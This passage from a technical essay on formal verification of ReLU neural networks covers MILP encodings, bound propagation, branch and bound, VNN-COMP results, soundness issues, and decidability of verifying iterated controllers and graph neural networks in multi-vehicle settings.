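h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·d, h ≤ z − L·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last condition becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, so the ReLU is on. If d = 0, the third condition forces h to be 0, and h ≥ z then means that z is not positive, so the ReLU is off. In each case, one of the last two conditions has no effect because U and −L are large enough. These two conditions are called big-M constraints because such a constant is usually called M.

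Any sufficiently large constants give a correct encoding, but their size affects the speed. Solvers begin by relaxing the problem, letting d take any value between 0 and 1, because the relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program. Eliminating d from the last two conditions leaves

h ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L)

With L = −1 and U = 1, this allows h to be as large as 1/2 when z = 0, though the true value is 0. With L = −1000 and U = 1000, it allows h to be as large as 500, so the relaxation barely constrains h. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant for every ReLU in the encoding they gave to Gurobi, which may partly explain why Gurobi performed poorly once it had to split. Later verifiers first compute tight values of L and U for each ReLU.

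### Bound propagation, with one bound by hand

Bound propagation computes these limits layer by layer. The simplest version computes a separate range for each unit. For inputs between 0 and 1, it gave a range of 0 to 2 for the output of Bollig's maximum network. A better version bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs and substitutes numbers only at the end.

In the maximum network, h2 equals x2 in this region and h3 is always 0. Only h1 is unstable, because its input z = x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1. The relaxation above gives h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2, and therefore

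y = h1 + x2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2

The right-hand side is largest when both inputs are 1, which gives y ≤ 1.5. This improves on 2 because the −x2 inside the first term cancels half of the x2 that follows. The actual maximum is 1. If the forbidden region is y ≥ 1.5, as before, this bound narrowly fails to exclude it.

A verifier has more choice of lower bound, because h ≥ αz is true for every α between 0 and 1. It can adjust α separately for each unstable neuron to get the best final bound, using the same gradient methods that train networks. α-CROWN is a widely used technique of this kind.

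### Branch and bound

If the bound isn't good enough, the verifier splits the region and computes new bounds for each part. Halving the range of x1 is enough in the example. When x1 is at most 1/2, z lies between −1 and 1/2, so h1 ≤ (z + 1)/3 and

y ≤ (x1 + 2·x2 + 1)/3 ≤ 7/6

When x1 is at least 1/2, z lies between −1/2 and 1, so h1 ≤ (2z + 1)/3 and

y ≤ (2·x1 + x2 + 1)/3 ≤ 4/3

Both results are below 1.5, so the network never produces the forbidden output. The verifier could also have split on whether h1 is on or off. Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few, but with thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on unstable neurons.

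Branch and bound repeats these steps until it excludes the forbidden region in every branch or finds a counterexample. Most tools look for a counterexample first, by sampling or by following the network's gradient towards the forbidden region, because finding one makes the bounding unnecessary. Graphics processors suit the method because they can compute bounds for many branches at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in this annual contest all combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

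Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. If z always lies between 0 and 2, a ReLU applied to z is stable, because it is always on. But z also equals 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), and both of these ReLUs are unstable. Relusplitter, one of the contest's benchmarks, rewrites networks in a similar way, including some from ACAS Xu, so that the function stays the same but more neurons are unstable. The two leading tools still answered all 120 of its queries, while a weaker one, n2v, answered 33.

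### What verifiers could do in 2026

ACAS Xu is now one of the contest's easier benchmarks. Its 186 queries cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each other property on one network, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. In Ladner and colleagues' results, three tools answered every query, including property 7. They proved that the property holds in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries in the list. These tools ran on newer hardware with a graphics processor, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement over Reluplex.

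The contest has also grown. The 2025 edition had 8 teams, 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, correctly answered 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 94%.

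All but two of the 209 queries it missed involve networks that classify or generate images. Of these, 77 are in a benchmark of small vision transformers and 40 are in a benchmark of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs. Both benchmarks have a limit of 100 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN answered all 338 queries in the four regular benchmarks that come from control, where the networks have between two and six inputs.

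The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winner proved all 18 queries about it, but some of them let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable.

### Rounding errors and wrong answers

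Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. A rounding error could in principle lead it to report an unsafe network as safe. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilt the equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues said this made the results more credible but did not guarantee soundness.

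The developers of the verifier PyRAT say that its results account for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. A verifier can do this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed range contains the exact one. It can also write out a proof for a simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require such proofs for every claim of safety, but the 2026 contest did not require them.

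Rounding also affects counterexamples. The organisers recompute each one with a fixed version of a standard program. Since 2026 the input has had to satisfy the conditions exactly, but a tool still gets full points if the output misses the forbidden region by at most 0.0001. Such a near miss does not count against a tool that called the same network safe. In an extended benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 queries safe, while two other tools each reported counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one query received both answers. The controller is so close to its limit there that whether it counts as safe depends on which computer evaluates the network. None of the tools lost points for the disagreement.

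Programming mistakes are probably a bigger problem than rounding. In the regular track, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Agate gave 955, mostly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. Vibecheck, in second place, gave none, although its two developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

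These counts understate unsound claims of safety, because the organisers can usually detect one only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported that it had verified all 200 queries in the vision transformer benchmark, where no other tool verified more than 123. It received full points, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most queries with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. SobolBox scored points for 115 ACAS Xu queries that it reported as safe, even though its developer says it estimates output ranges from samples and cannot prove them. A regulator would have to check how a tool reached its answers as well as how often other tools have contradicted them.

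### Does the worst case matter in practice?

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a manufacturer has only one network to verify. Katz and colleagues expected reasonable running times in practice, because solvers often handle other NP-complete problems well. Later results support them. ACAS Xu queries that took hours or days in 2017 now take seconds, although the networks weren't designed for verification. Kuper, Katz and colleagues note in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that the developers split one large network into 45 because of hardware limits, which happened to make verification easier. A manufacturer who plans for verification can also choose an architecture that is easier to verify. Kuper and colleagues found in early experiments that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

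The best tools have solved even queries on networks built to be hard. SAT ReLU, a contest benchmark, encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, using gadgets like those in the NP-completeness proof. Each formula has up to 100 variables, and so up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Four tools answered all 100 queries correctly.

This last result is weaker than it looks, since dedicated logic solvers solve random formulas with 100 variables almost instantly. Half of the formulas have a solution, so the correct answer for them is a counterexample. Among the other tools, NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 safety proofs. ACT found all 50 and completed one proof. These tools found faults much more easily than they proved that there were none, as one would expect if safe networks have no short proofs in general.

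Timeouts are the more serious objection, because they also occur on trained networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make them easy to certify. He gave α,β-CROWN 60,000 queries about them, with 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994 queries, or 5%, and on 14% of the queries about the worst network. Ladner and colleagues selected 60 of these queries for the contest, deliberately including hard ones, and the winner answered 38.

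Training for certification also reduces accuracy. Kaulen tested two sizes of change on one standard set of photographs. Two networks built to tolerate the larger change classify only about 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with about 84% for the networks built for smaller changes. A manufacturer might not accept that loss, but networks trained only for accuracy tend to do worse in verification. In a benchmark of traffic sign classifiers whose description mentions no training for robustness, no tool proved any of the 45 queries safe. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 and left 9 undecided.

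The contest's 94% also depends on which problems people submit. Benchmark designers reduced the number of layers in the vision transformer benchmark and replaced most of the detector in an object detection benchmark with a much smaller network. Some designers also remove easy queries, which lowers the figure. The 94% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a verifier can handle a network from a real product.

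NP-completeness is largely no longer a practical obstacle to verifying a policy with five inputs that advises one aircraft about one other. The evidence for networks with more inputs is much less encouraging, and each additional vehicle that a network has to take into account adds inputs.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. Property 3, for example, covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, flying almost straight at the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960, so the gap shrinks by at least about 1,940 feet per second, and the aircraft meet in less than one second unless they are at different heights. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 22 feet. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in this situation, but not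 that the warning comes early enough to help.

Property 3 also doesn't specify which way the aircraft turns. A network that advised "strong left" and then "strong right" would satisfy it both times, while the ownship flew more or less straight on. Ruling this out requires analysing the closed loop over a sequence of advisories, because each advisory changes the ownship's path and partly determines which of the 45 networks is used next.

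Katz and colleagues left this for future work. They suggested combining their method with separate work that analyzed ACAS X's lookup table to find regions where no collision can occur. Any such proof needs assumptions that the ten properties don't require, about how quickly the ownship follows an advisory, how accurate its sensors are, and what the intruder may do in the meantime. If the intruder also carries ACAS Xu, its turns depend on the ownship's, so a proof has to cover both aircraft's networks together.

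## Many time steps: iterating a learned model

A learned dynamics model predicts only one step, just as an ACAS Xu network gives only one advisory. To find out whether two vehicles could collide within ten seconds, an engineer has to apply the model repeatedly to its own predictions. The verification query is still NP-complete if the number of steps is modest and fixed, but no algorithm can determine for every network whether a collision ever happens.

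### Unrolling

Unrolling means writing several applications of a model as a single deeper network. If f predicts the next state, then f(f(f(x))) predicts the state after three steps and has three times as many layers. In a closed loop, each copy of the dynamics model follows a copy of the policy. Any unknown action by another vehicle becomes an extra input at each step.

A collision can happen at any step, so it isn't enough to check the last one. One solution is to let the unrolled network keep track of the smallest gap so far. If m is this minimum and g is the next predicted gap, the new minimum is

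m − ReLU(m − g)

which costs one ReLU per step. The query is then whether the final m can be 5 metres or less.

The iterated model is an ordinary ReLU network, so the NP-completeness theorem and the verifiers that work on ACAS Xu both apply to it. But it can be very large. With six bodies, 100 steps of Battaglia and colleagues' interaction network take 1.86 million ReLU evaluations.

The number of linear pieces can grow much faster than the number of ReLUs. For x between 0 and 1, the function

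T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and then falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. T(T(x)) has four, because each half of the graph of T already covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Every further application doubles the number. Ten applications use 20 ReLUs and give 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 ReLUs in a single hidden layer with one input give at most 21. Thirty applications give more than a billion.

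### A control loop that runs a program

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) studies reachability with no limit on the number of steps. In its closed loops, a ReLU network chooses a control signal u, and the plant, the physical system under control, responds with the next state. Researchers already knew that a sufficiently complicated plant makes the problem undecidable even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore chose a plant that only copies the control signal, so that the next state is u, and proved that the problem is still undecidable.

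The proof uses two-counter machines, which have two counters holding whole numbers from 0 upwards and a program with numbered lines. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is 0), jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop the program. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops.

The state of the control loop consists of the current line number p and the two counters c0 and c1. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction. Suppose line 4 is "if c0 is 0, go to line 9". If c0 is not 0, the program continues with line 5. The network first has to detect whether p is 4. The spike function from the discussion of testing does this, with its centre at 4 and ε = 1:

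a = ReLU(p − 3) − 2 ReLU(p − 4) + ReLU(p − 5)

For whole numbers, a is 1 if p = 4 and 0 otherwise. One more ReLU adds the test on the counter:

z = ReLU(a − c0)

This is 1 only if p is 4 and c0 is 0. The new line number is

p' = p + a + 4z

and the counters stay the same.

| State (p, c0, c1) | a | z | New line number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 7) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| (4, 3, 7) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| (6, 0, 7) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

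In the last row, the program is on line 6, so this part of the network changes nothing and the part for line 6 carries out the instruction. The other instructions are simpler. If a is the signal that an instruction's own line is active, c0 + a adds 1 to the counter and ReLU(c0 − a) subtracts 1.

Schilling and Zimmermann run the parts for all the lines in parallel. Only one part changes the state, and the others output it unchanged. The network adds up all the outputs and subtracts the surplus copies of the state. A program with ten lines needs nine parts, because the "stop" line needs none, so the network subtracts eight copies.

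The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and the forbidden region contains every state in which p is the number of the "stop" line. The loop enters this region if and only if the program stops, so an algorithm that solved every reachability problem of this kind would decide whether any given program stops. The construction needs only whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It has a single starting state, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty about where the vehicles start.

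If the loop reaches the forbidden region, an algorithm that checks one step after another will still detect this eventually. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that this also works for a whole region of starting states if the plant is simple enough. Their examples include plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, which can describe adaptive cruise control. But if the system is safe, the search may never end.

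Some systems can still be proved safe for all time, even though the general problem is undecidable. For example, if a set contains only safe states, and every step from a state in the set ends in the set, then a system that starts there stays safe. But no method can always find a proof when the system is safe and a counterexample when it isn't.

The construction has a weakness as a model of vehicles because its counters can grow without limit, whereas a car's position and speed stay within known ranges.

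### How the number of steps changes the problem

In the preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved hardness for systems that stay within fixed ranges. Their state is four numbers between 0 and 1, and no hidden layer of their network has more than four neurons. They asked whether some starting state in a given region leads to the forbidden region within T steps, and found that the difficulty depends on how T is specified.

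| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T written in unary | NP-complete |
| T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

Unary notation writes a number as that many marks, so a limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 symbols. In binary, the same limit takes 10 digits, and a limit of one billion takes 30. The choice of notation matters because complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time against the length of its input. Simulating a billion steps is a modest amount of work relative to the input length if the limit is written in unary, but an exponential amount if it is written in binary.

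NEXP is the class of problems where every yes answer has evidence that you can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved this for NP-complete problems.

For vehicles, the unary case is usually the relevant one. A controller that acts ten times per second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, and an engineer can write out 100 copies of the network. At that rate, a billion steps would take more than three years, so the binary case applies to claims about a system's whole service life rather than a single encounter.

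Unrolling turns the theorem's unary case into a query about an ordinary network that is deep but only four neurons wide. Verification is therefore NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and four neurons per layer, if they can have many layers. According to Bournez and colleagues, verification takes polynomial time for networks one neuron wide, and the case of two neurons is open.

### Storing a tape in a number

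The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time and then moves one cell to the left or right. The network stores the symbols on the tape as the digits of a number in base 4, using the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is

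1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64

Ordinary binary digits would not work. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number although they begin with different digits, and a ReLU network cannot jump from one answer to another at a single point. With the digits 1 and 3, every number that begins with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every number that begins with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap leaves room for a slope between the two answers:

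first digit = 1 + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4)

To move to the next cell, the network computes 4x and subtracts the first digit, which moves the remaining digits up one place. For example, 31/64 (0.133 in base 4) becomes 31/16 − 1 = 15/16 (0.33 in base 4).

One of the four numbers in the state holds the tape to the left of the head. Another holds the machine's internal state followed by the rest of the tape. A third holds intermediate results.

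The fourth number excludes invalid inputs, as the bool gadget does in the NP-completeness proof. Almost all points in the input region have a digit 0 or 2, which stands for no symbol. With such an input, the network could otherwise reach the forbidden region even though the Turing machine never stops. A finite ReLU network cannot check infinitely many digits at once, so Bournez and colleagues check each digit when the head reaches it. The fourth number starts at 0, rises when the network reads an invalid digit, and never falls. For example, the input 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its first digit is invalid, so the fourth number rises to 1/2 in the first step. The forbidden region requires this number to be 0, so the input can never become a false counterexample.

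Undecidability here depends on exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. A standard 64-bit number holds about 26 digits in base 4, so on a real computer the simulated tape would soon run out. A loop with finite precision and no outside input has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat one, which makes the question decidable in principle. This helps little in practice because four 64-bit numbers can take about 10⁷⁷ combinations of values.

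### Approximate answers and smooth activation functions

An engineer might accept an estimate of the worst output over all starting states and steps. Bournez and colleagues state that computing this estimate with an error below 1/4 is just as hard: NP-hard with a unary limit, NEXP-hard with a binary limit and undecidable with no limit. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so always answering 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

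This claim is less secure than the main theorem because it has only a one-sentence sketch instead of a full proof. A slightly invalid digit raises the fourth number only slightly, and the sketch does not show in detail why such inputs still leave a clear gap between the yes and no cases.

They also extend the result to smooth activation functions, with some tolerance for error. They allow this tolerance because exact queries are linked to Tarski's open problem about exponentials. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves this link for a set of activation functions that includes the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. With the tolerance, the verifier must answer yes if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region, and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable.

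Bournez and colleagues conclude that this version is NP-complete for networks six neurons wide with almost any common activation function. Four of the neurons approximately copy the four numbers in the state, and the other two approximate a ReLU. The hardness proof relies on the same gap between yes and no instances. Isac and colleagues point out that approximate queries were already known to be NP-complete for networks of unrestricted width. The six-neuron result covers only limits written in unary, because approximation errors can grow at every step. The binary case is open.

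### Why errors grow in reachable sets

Tools that verify closed loops usually compute the set of reachable states one time step at a time. The exact sets soon become complicated, because a ReLU network can turn one polytope into a union of many. Most tools therefore replace each exact set with a simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation. This is sound, because if the larger set does not overlap the forbidden region, neither does the exact one. But the next step starts from the larger set, which includes states the system cannot reach, and its own over-approximation adds more of them.

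Consider a car that tries to stay 10 metres behind another. Let e be the difference between the actual gap and 10 metres, and let v be the speed at which the gap is growing. The controller measures e and takes one second to reach the speed that would have cancelled it. With steps of one second, the system is

e' = e + v

v' = −e

Suppose e and v both start between −1 and 1. The car oscillates, and every state returns to its starting value after six steps. The table compares the exact range of e with the results of a simple method that stores a separate range for each variable.

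| Step | Exact range of e | Computed range of e | Computed range of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±2 | ±2 | ±1 |
| 2 | ±1 | ±3 | ±2 |
| 3 | ±1 | ±5 | ±3 |
| 4 | ±2 | ±8 | ±5 |
| 5 | ±1 | ±13 | ±8 |
| 6 | ±1 | ±21 | ±13 |

At step 5, the computed range includes e = −13, which would be a collision, although the actual gap never falls below 8 metres. The range is too wide because bounding e and v separately loses the connection between them. After the first step, for example, e can be 2 only if v is −1, but the separate ranges also allow e = 2 with v = 1.

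A better method writes each state as a function of the starting state, as linear bound propagation does. In this example, that gives the exact ranges because there are no ReLUs. In a ReLU network, the relaxation of each unstable neuron adds some error, and later steps can enlarge it. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most L and adds a new error of at most δ, the total after t steps is at most

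δ (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1))

After ten steps, this bound is less than 2δ for L = 1/2, exactly 10δ for L = 1, and 349,525δ for L = 4. The same formula bounds the difference between a learned model's predictions and the real vehicles' motion, where δ is the model's largest one-step error and L is its Lipschitz constant.

### Exact sets with a limit on their size

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents a method that lets the user choose how much precision to give up. It represents a reachable set as a hybrid zonotope, in which each point is a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Some weights can take any value between −1 and 1, while others must be exactly −1 or 1. Linear equations can also constrain the weights.

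A weight with only two possible values works as an on/off switch for an unstable ReLU, like the 0/1 variable in a mixed-integer linear program, so the description of the reachable set can be exact. Each unstable ReLU adds one switch, four continuous weights and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of unstable ReLUs. But with N unstable ReLUs, the set can consist of up to 2ᴺ pieces, and checking whether it overlaps the forbidden region means solving a mixed-integer linear program, which can take time exponential in N.

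The method also stores each reachable state together with the starting state that leads to it, so it keeps the connections that storing separate ranges would lose.

To limit computation, the user sets a maximum number of switches. Any unstable ReLU without a switch gets the usual linear relaxation, which replaces its bent graph with a triangle. If the ReLU's input ranges from −a to b, the triangle has an area of ab/2. For a range from −1 to 1 the area is 0.5, and for a range from −0.1 to 2 it is 0.1. The method ranks the unstable ReLUs in all layers and time steps by this area and assigns switches to those with the largest triangles. More switches never make the computed set larger, and with enough of them it is exact. Ranking by area is only a heuristic, because a small error in one neuron can affect later steps more than a large error in another.

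Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts that interact through springs and dampers. They trained one network to predict the carts' motion and another to imitate their controller. Both are recurrent networks, which keep a memory from one step to the next. The first has 4 memory units and the second has 8. The number of unstable ReLUs rose from 3 at step 2 to 5, 6 and 9 at steps 3, 4 and 5. With nine switches, the method computed the exact reachable sets. With two, it computed larger sets that contained them. Zhang and Xu also worked backwards from an unsafe region to find the starting states that lead to it at step 5.

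Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the test covers 0.4 seconds. If the number of unstable ReLUs kept rising by about two per step, there would be about 100 after five seconds. The sets are exact only for the two trained networks, and the analysis does not bound how far those networks differ from the real carts or their original controller.

### Does contraction make the problem easier?

One reply to the hardness results is that a real machine's starting state tends to matter less over time, because friction slows the machine down and controllers correct its errors. A system is contracting if every step brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. The Turing machine construction requires differences between states to grow. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4, so digits far behind the point eventually move to the front. In a contracting system, small differences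 between states shrink, and the information in those digits fades.

This reply is right about unlimited time for contracting systems. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contracting system that stays within a closed region has exactly one resting state, and every trajectory approaches it. If each step reduces distances by 10% and every starting state is within 1 metre of the resting state, then after 44 steps every trajectory is within 1 centimetre of it. If the forbidden region is more than 1 centimetre from the resting state, verifying that the first 44 steps are safe proves that the system is safe forever.

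Bournez and colleagues discuss a weaker condition, under which no step increases the distance between two states but the distance may stay the same. They conjecture that reachability within a time limit is then no longer NEXP-complete and that undecidability disappears too, and they list this among their open problems. Some kinds of network satisfy the condition by design, and training can also limit how strongly a network amplifies differences.

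Contraction can remove the difficulty of verifying a system over unlimited time, but verifying a single step remains NP-hard. Dividing the output of any ReLU network by a large enough constant makes the network contracting, and dividing the threshold that defines the forbidden region by the same constant leaves the answer to the query unchanged.

It also doesn't guarantee that over-approximations stay small. Suppose the controller in the car example responds half as strongly, so that v' = −e/2. After four steps, every state is a quarter of its original size, with the opposite sign. The exact range of e has shrunk from ±1 to ±0.25, but the method with separate ranges computes ±4.75. A single step can also take the car further from its resting state. For example, the state (1, 1) first moves to (2, −0.5), so a test that looks at one step using ordinary distance would not show that the car settles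 down.

Interaction between vehicles can also work against contraction. When two robots meet head-on, a tiny difference in their positions may decide whether they pass on the left or the right, and a moment later the two possible outcomes are metres apart. ACAS Xu creates similar divergence when it switches between "strong left" and "strong right". A few such steps enlarge any error already in a reachable set, and they tend to occur when a collision is close. They are still far from the endless, exact multiplication in the Turing machine proof.

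## Many agents: graph networks and groups of unknown size

Each additional agent enlarges the verification query by adding ReLUs to the network and dimensions to its input. If the number of agents isn't known in advance, there are infinitely many queries, one for each group size. For some networks, no algorithm can answer all of them together.

### Counting ReLUs

Take a learned dynamics model in the pairwise form of Battaglia and colleagues, with 64 ReLUs in the edge network and 64 in the node network. N agents form N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so one time step uses

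64·N(N − 1) + 64·N = 64·N²

Suppose a graph network uses 64 ReLUs for each directed edge and 64 for each agent. If all N agents are connected to one another, one step uses 64·N(N − 1) + 64·N = 64·N² ReLUs, and 20 unrolled steps use 1,280·N². If each agent has only three neighbours, one step uses 64·3N + 64·N = 256·N ReLUs, and 20 steps use 5,120·N.

| Agents | ReLUs in 20 steps, all pairs | ReLUs in 20 steps, three neighbours each |
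|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,120 | – |
| 10 | 128,000 | 51,200 |
| 100 | 12,800,000 | 512,000 |

These figures cover only the dynamics model. If the agents have learned policies, the unrolled network also contains a copy of the policy for each agent at each step.

The last column applies only if the neighbours are known in advance. Masses in a string joined by springs keep the same neighbours, but robots whose neighbours are those within a sensing radius can change neighbours at every step. There are 11,180,820 ways to give each of ten numbered robots exactly three neighbours, although many of these arrangements cannot occur on a flat surface. A verifier can avoid listing them by including an edge network for every pair and adding a 0/1 variable that switches the pair's messages on or off. This brings the count back to 128,000 ReLUs, plus 45 switches per step. Bounds on the robots' positions can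 reduce the count again, because the verifier can drop any pair that provably stays out of range.

The ReLU count indicates how hard a query is, but it does not determine the running time. If X confines each agent to a small region, many of the ReLUs may be stable. Symmetry can also help. Suppose all agents are identical, and renumbering them leaves X and B unchanged. Renumbering the agents in a counterexample then gives another counterexample, so the verifier only needs to check cases where the agents are numbered from left to right. With ten agents, that is one of 3,628,800 possible orderings.

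### More agents, more dimensions

The number of inputs matters even if the number of ReLUs stays the same. The table illustrates this with the earlier bound on the number of regions that k ReLUs in a single hidden layer can create in d-dimensional space. It uses 100 ReLUs, with a position and a speed as inputs for each car.

| Cars | Inputs | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.1 million |
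| 4 | 8 | 203 billion |
| 6 | 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

When d is much smaller than k, the bound grows roughly like k to the power d. For any fixed number of cars, the bound is polynomial in k, so checking the regions one by one takes polynomial time. But each additional car raises the exponent by two.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can output a positive number is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs, d. Complexity theorists believe that no W[1]-hard problem has an algorithm with a running time like 2ᵈ·k³, which is exponential in d but keeps the exponent of k at 3 however many cars there are. Under the exponential time hypothesis, going through all the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

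This result is about networks with arbitrary weights. A model that applies the same small edge network to every pair of cars has much less freedom in its weights, and the result does not establish that such models are equally hard to verify.

### One network for graphs of every size

A graph neural network accepts any number of agents, so an engineer may want a proof that covers every group size. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, studied when an algorithm can decide such questions. In their networks, each node v starts with a list of numbers, its label. In round i, it gets a new list

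x_v(i) = N_i(x_v(i−1), Σ_w x_w(i−1))

where the sum runs over v's neighbours w and N_i is a ReLU network. After the last round, the output can take one of two forms. A node-level output applies a final network to the numbers of one chosen node. A graph-level output first adds up the numbers of all the nodes and then applies a final network to the total.

For graph-level outputs, Sälzer and Lange proved that the verification query is undecidable if the graphs can be arbitrarily large, the nodes can have enough neighbours, and the labels can carry enough information. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a set of dominoes, each with one word on the top half and another on the bottom half. The question is whether some row of dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top as along the bottom. Take these two dominoes:

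- top "a", bottom "ab"
- top "ba", bottom "a"

Placed in this order, they spell "aba" on both halves. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists, because there is no general limit on how long the shortest solution may be.

A labelled graph can record a row of dominoes and the text it spells. The record is a correct solution if every node satisfies certain linear conditions on its own numbers and the sums of its neighbours' numbers. Sälzer and Lange use the name "graph linear programming" for the problem of finding a graph that satisfies such conditions. They proved that this problem is undecidable and translated a restricted version of it into the question of whether any graph makes a given network output 0. A network can combine the checks by giving each node a penalty, which is 0 if the node's conditions hold and positive otherwise, and adding up the penalties.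 The sum is 0 only if every node's conditions hold.

The control loops described earlier needed unlimited time to be undecidable, but here a single pass through the network is enough. A longer solution needs a larger graph but not more rounds.

For a graph with a fixed set of nodes and edges, the whole computation is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the labels. One can therefore check all graphs with one node, then all graphs with two nodes, and so on. As with the control loops, this search eventually finds a counterexample if one exists, but never ends if there is none.

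### Outputs for a single node

For node-level outputs, however, Sälzer and Lange proved that the query is decidable if there is a limit on the number of neighbours per node and linear inequalities describe the permitted labels and the forbidden outputs. The graph can still be arbitrarily large.

This works because information travels only one edge per round, so after two rounds a node's output depends only on nodes at most two edges away. If every node has at most six neighbours, there are at most 1 + 6 + 30 = 37 such nodes, including the node itself. A third round adds at most 150 more, for a total of 187. After three rounds, a robot in a swarm of a million therefore gets the same output as it would in a group of 187 with the same surroundings. These nodes can be connected in only finitely many ways, and each gives an ordinary verification query.

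The theorem guarantees an answer, but finding it may take a long time because the number of arrangements grows very fast and each can be a hard query. The limit also becomes less useful over several time steps. If the graph stays fixed, each agent has three neighbours and each step uses one round of messages, an agent's state after 20 steps can depend on up to 3,145,726 agents.

### From graphs to traffic and swarms

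In traffic, a graph-level output could be a risk score for a whole scene with any number of cars. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether some scene gets a score of exactly 0. Nor can any algorithm decide, for every network that rates scenes as "safe" or "dangerous", whether it correctly rates every scene in an unlimited set. A node-level output could be the acceleration that a policy chooses for one robot. If the number of neighbours each robot can have is limited, an algorithm can decide whether any robot in any swarm could receive a forbidden command.

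The translation is inexact in several ways. First, a road of limited length can hold only a limited number of cars. Any such limit makes the graph-level question decidable, because only finitely many graphs remain. The question may still be impractical to answer, since a motorway could hold thousands of cars.

Second, the theorem allows arbitrary graphs, whereas the positions of real vehicles determine which of them are neighbours, so the graphs in the proof need not correspond to any possible arrangement of cars. Establishing undecidability for graphs that come from positions on a plane would take a separate proof.

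Cars cannot overlap, so the number of neighbours always has a limit, but it can be very high. A circle with a radius of 50 metres has an area of about 7,850 square metres, and a car covers about 8, so nearly 1,000 cars could fit in it. A designer would probably prefer to count only the six nearest cars as neighbours. But then car A can be a neighbour of car B without B being a neighbour of A, which violates Sälzer and Lange's assumption that neighbours are always mutual.

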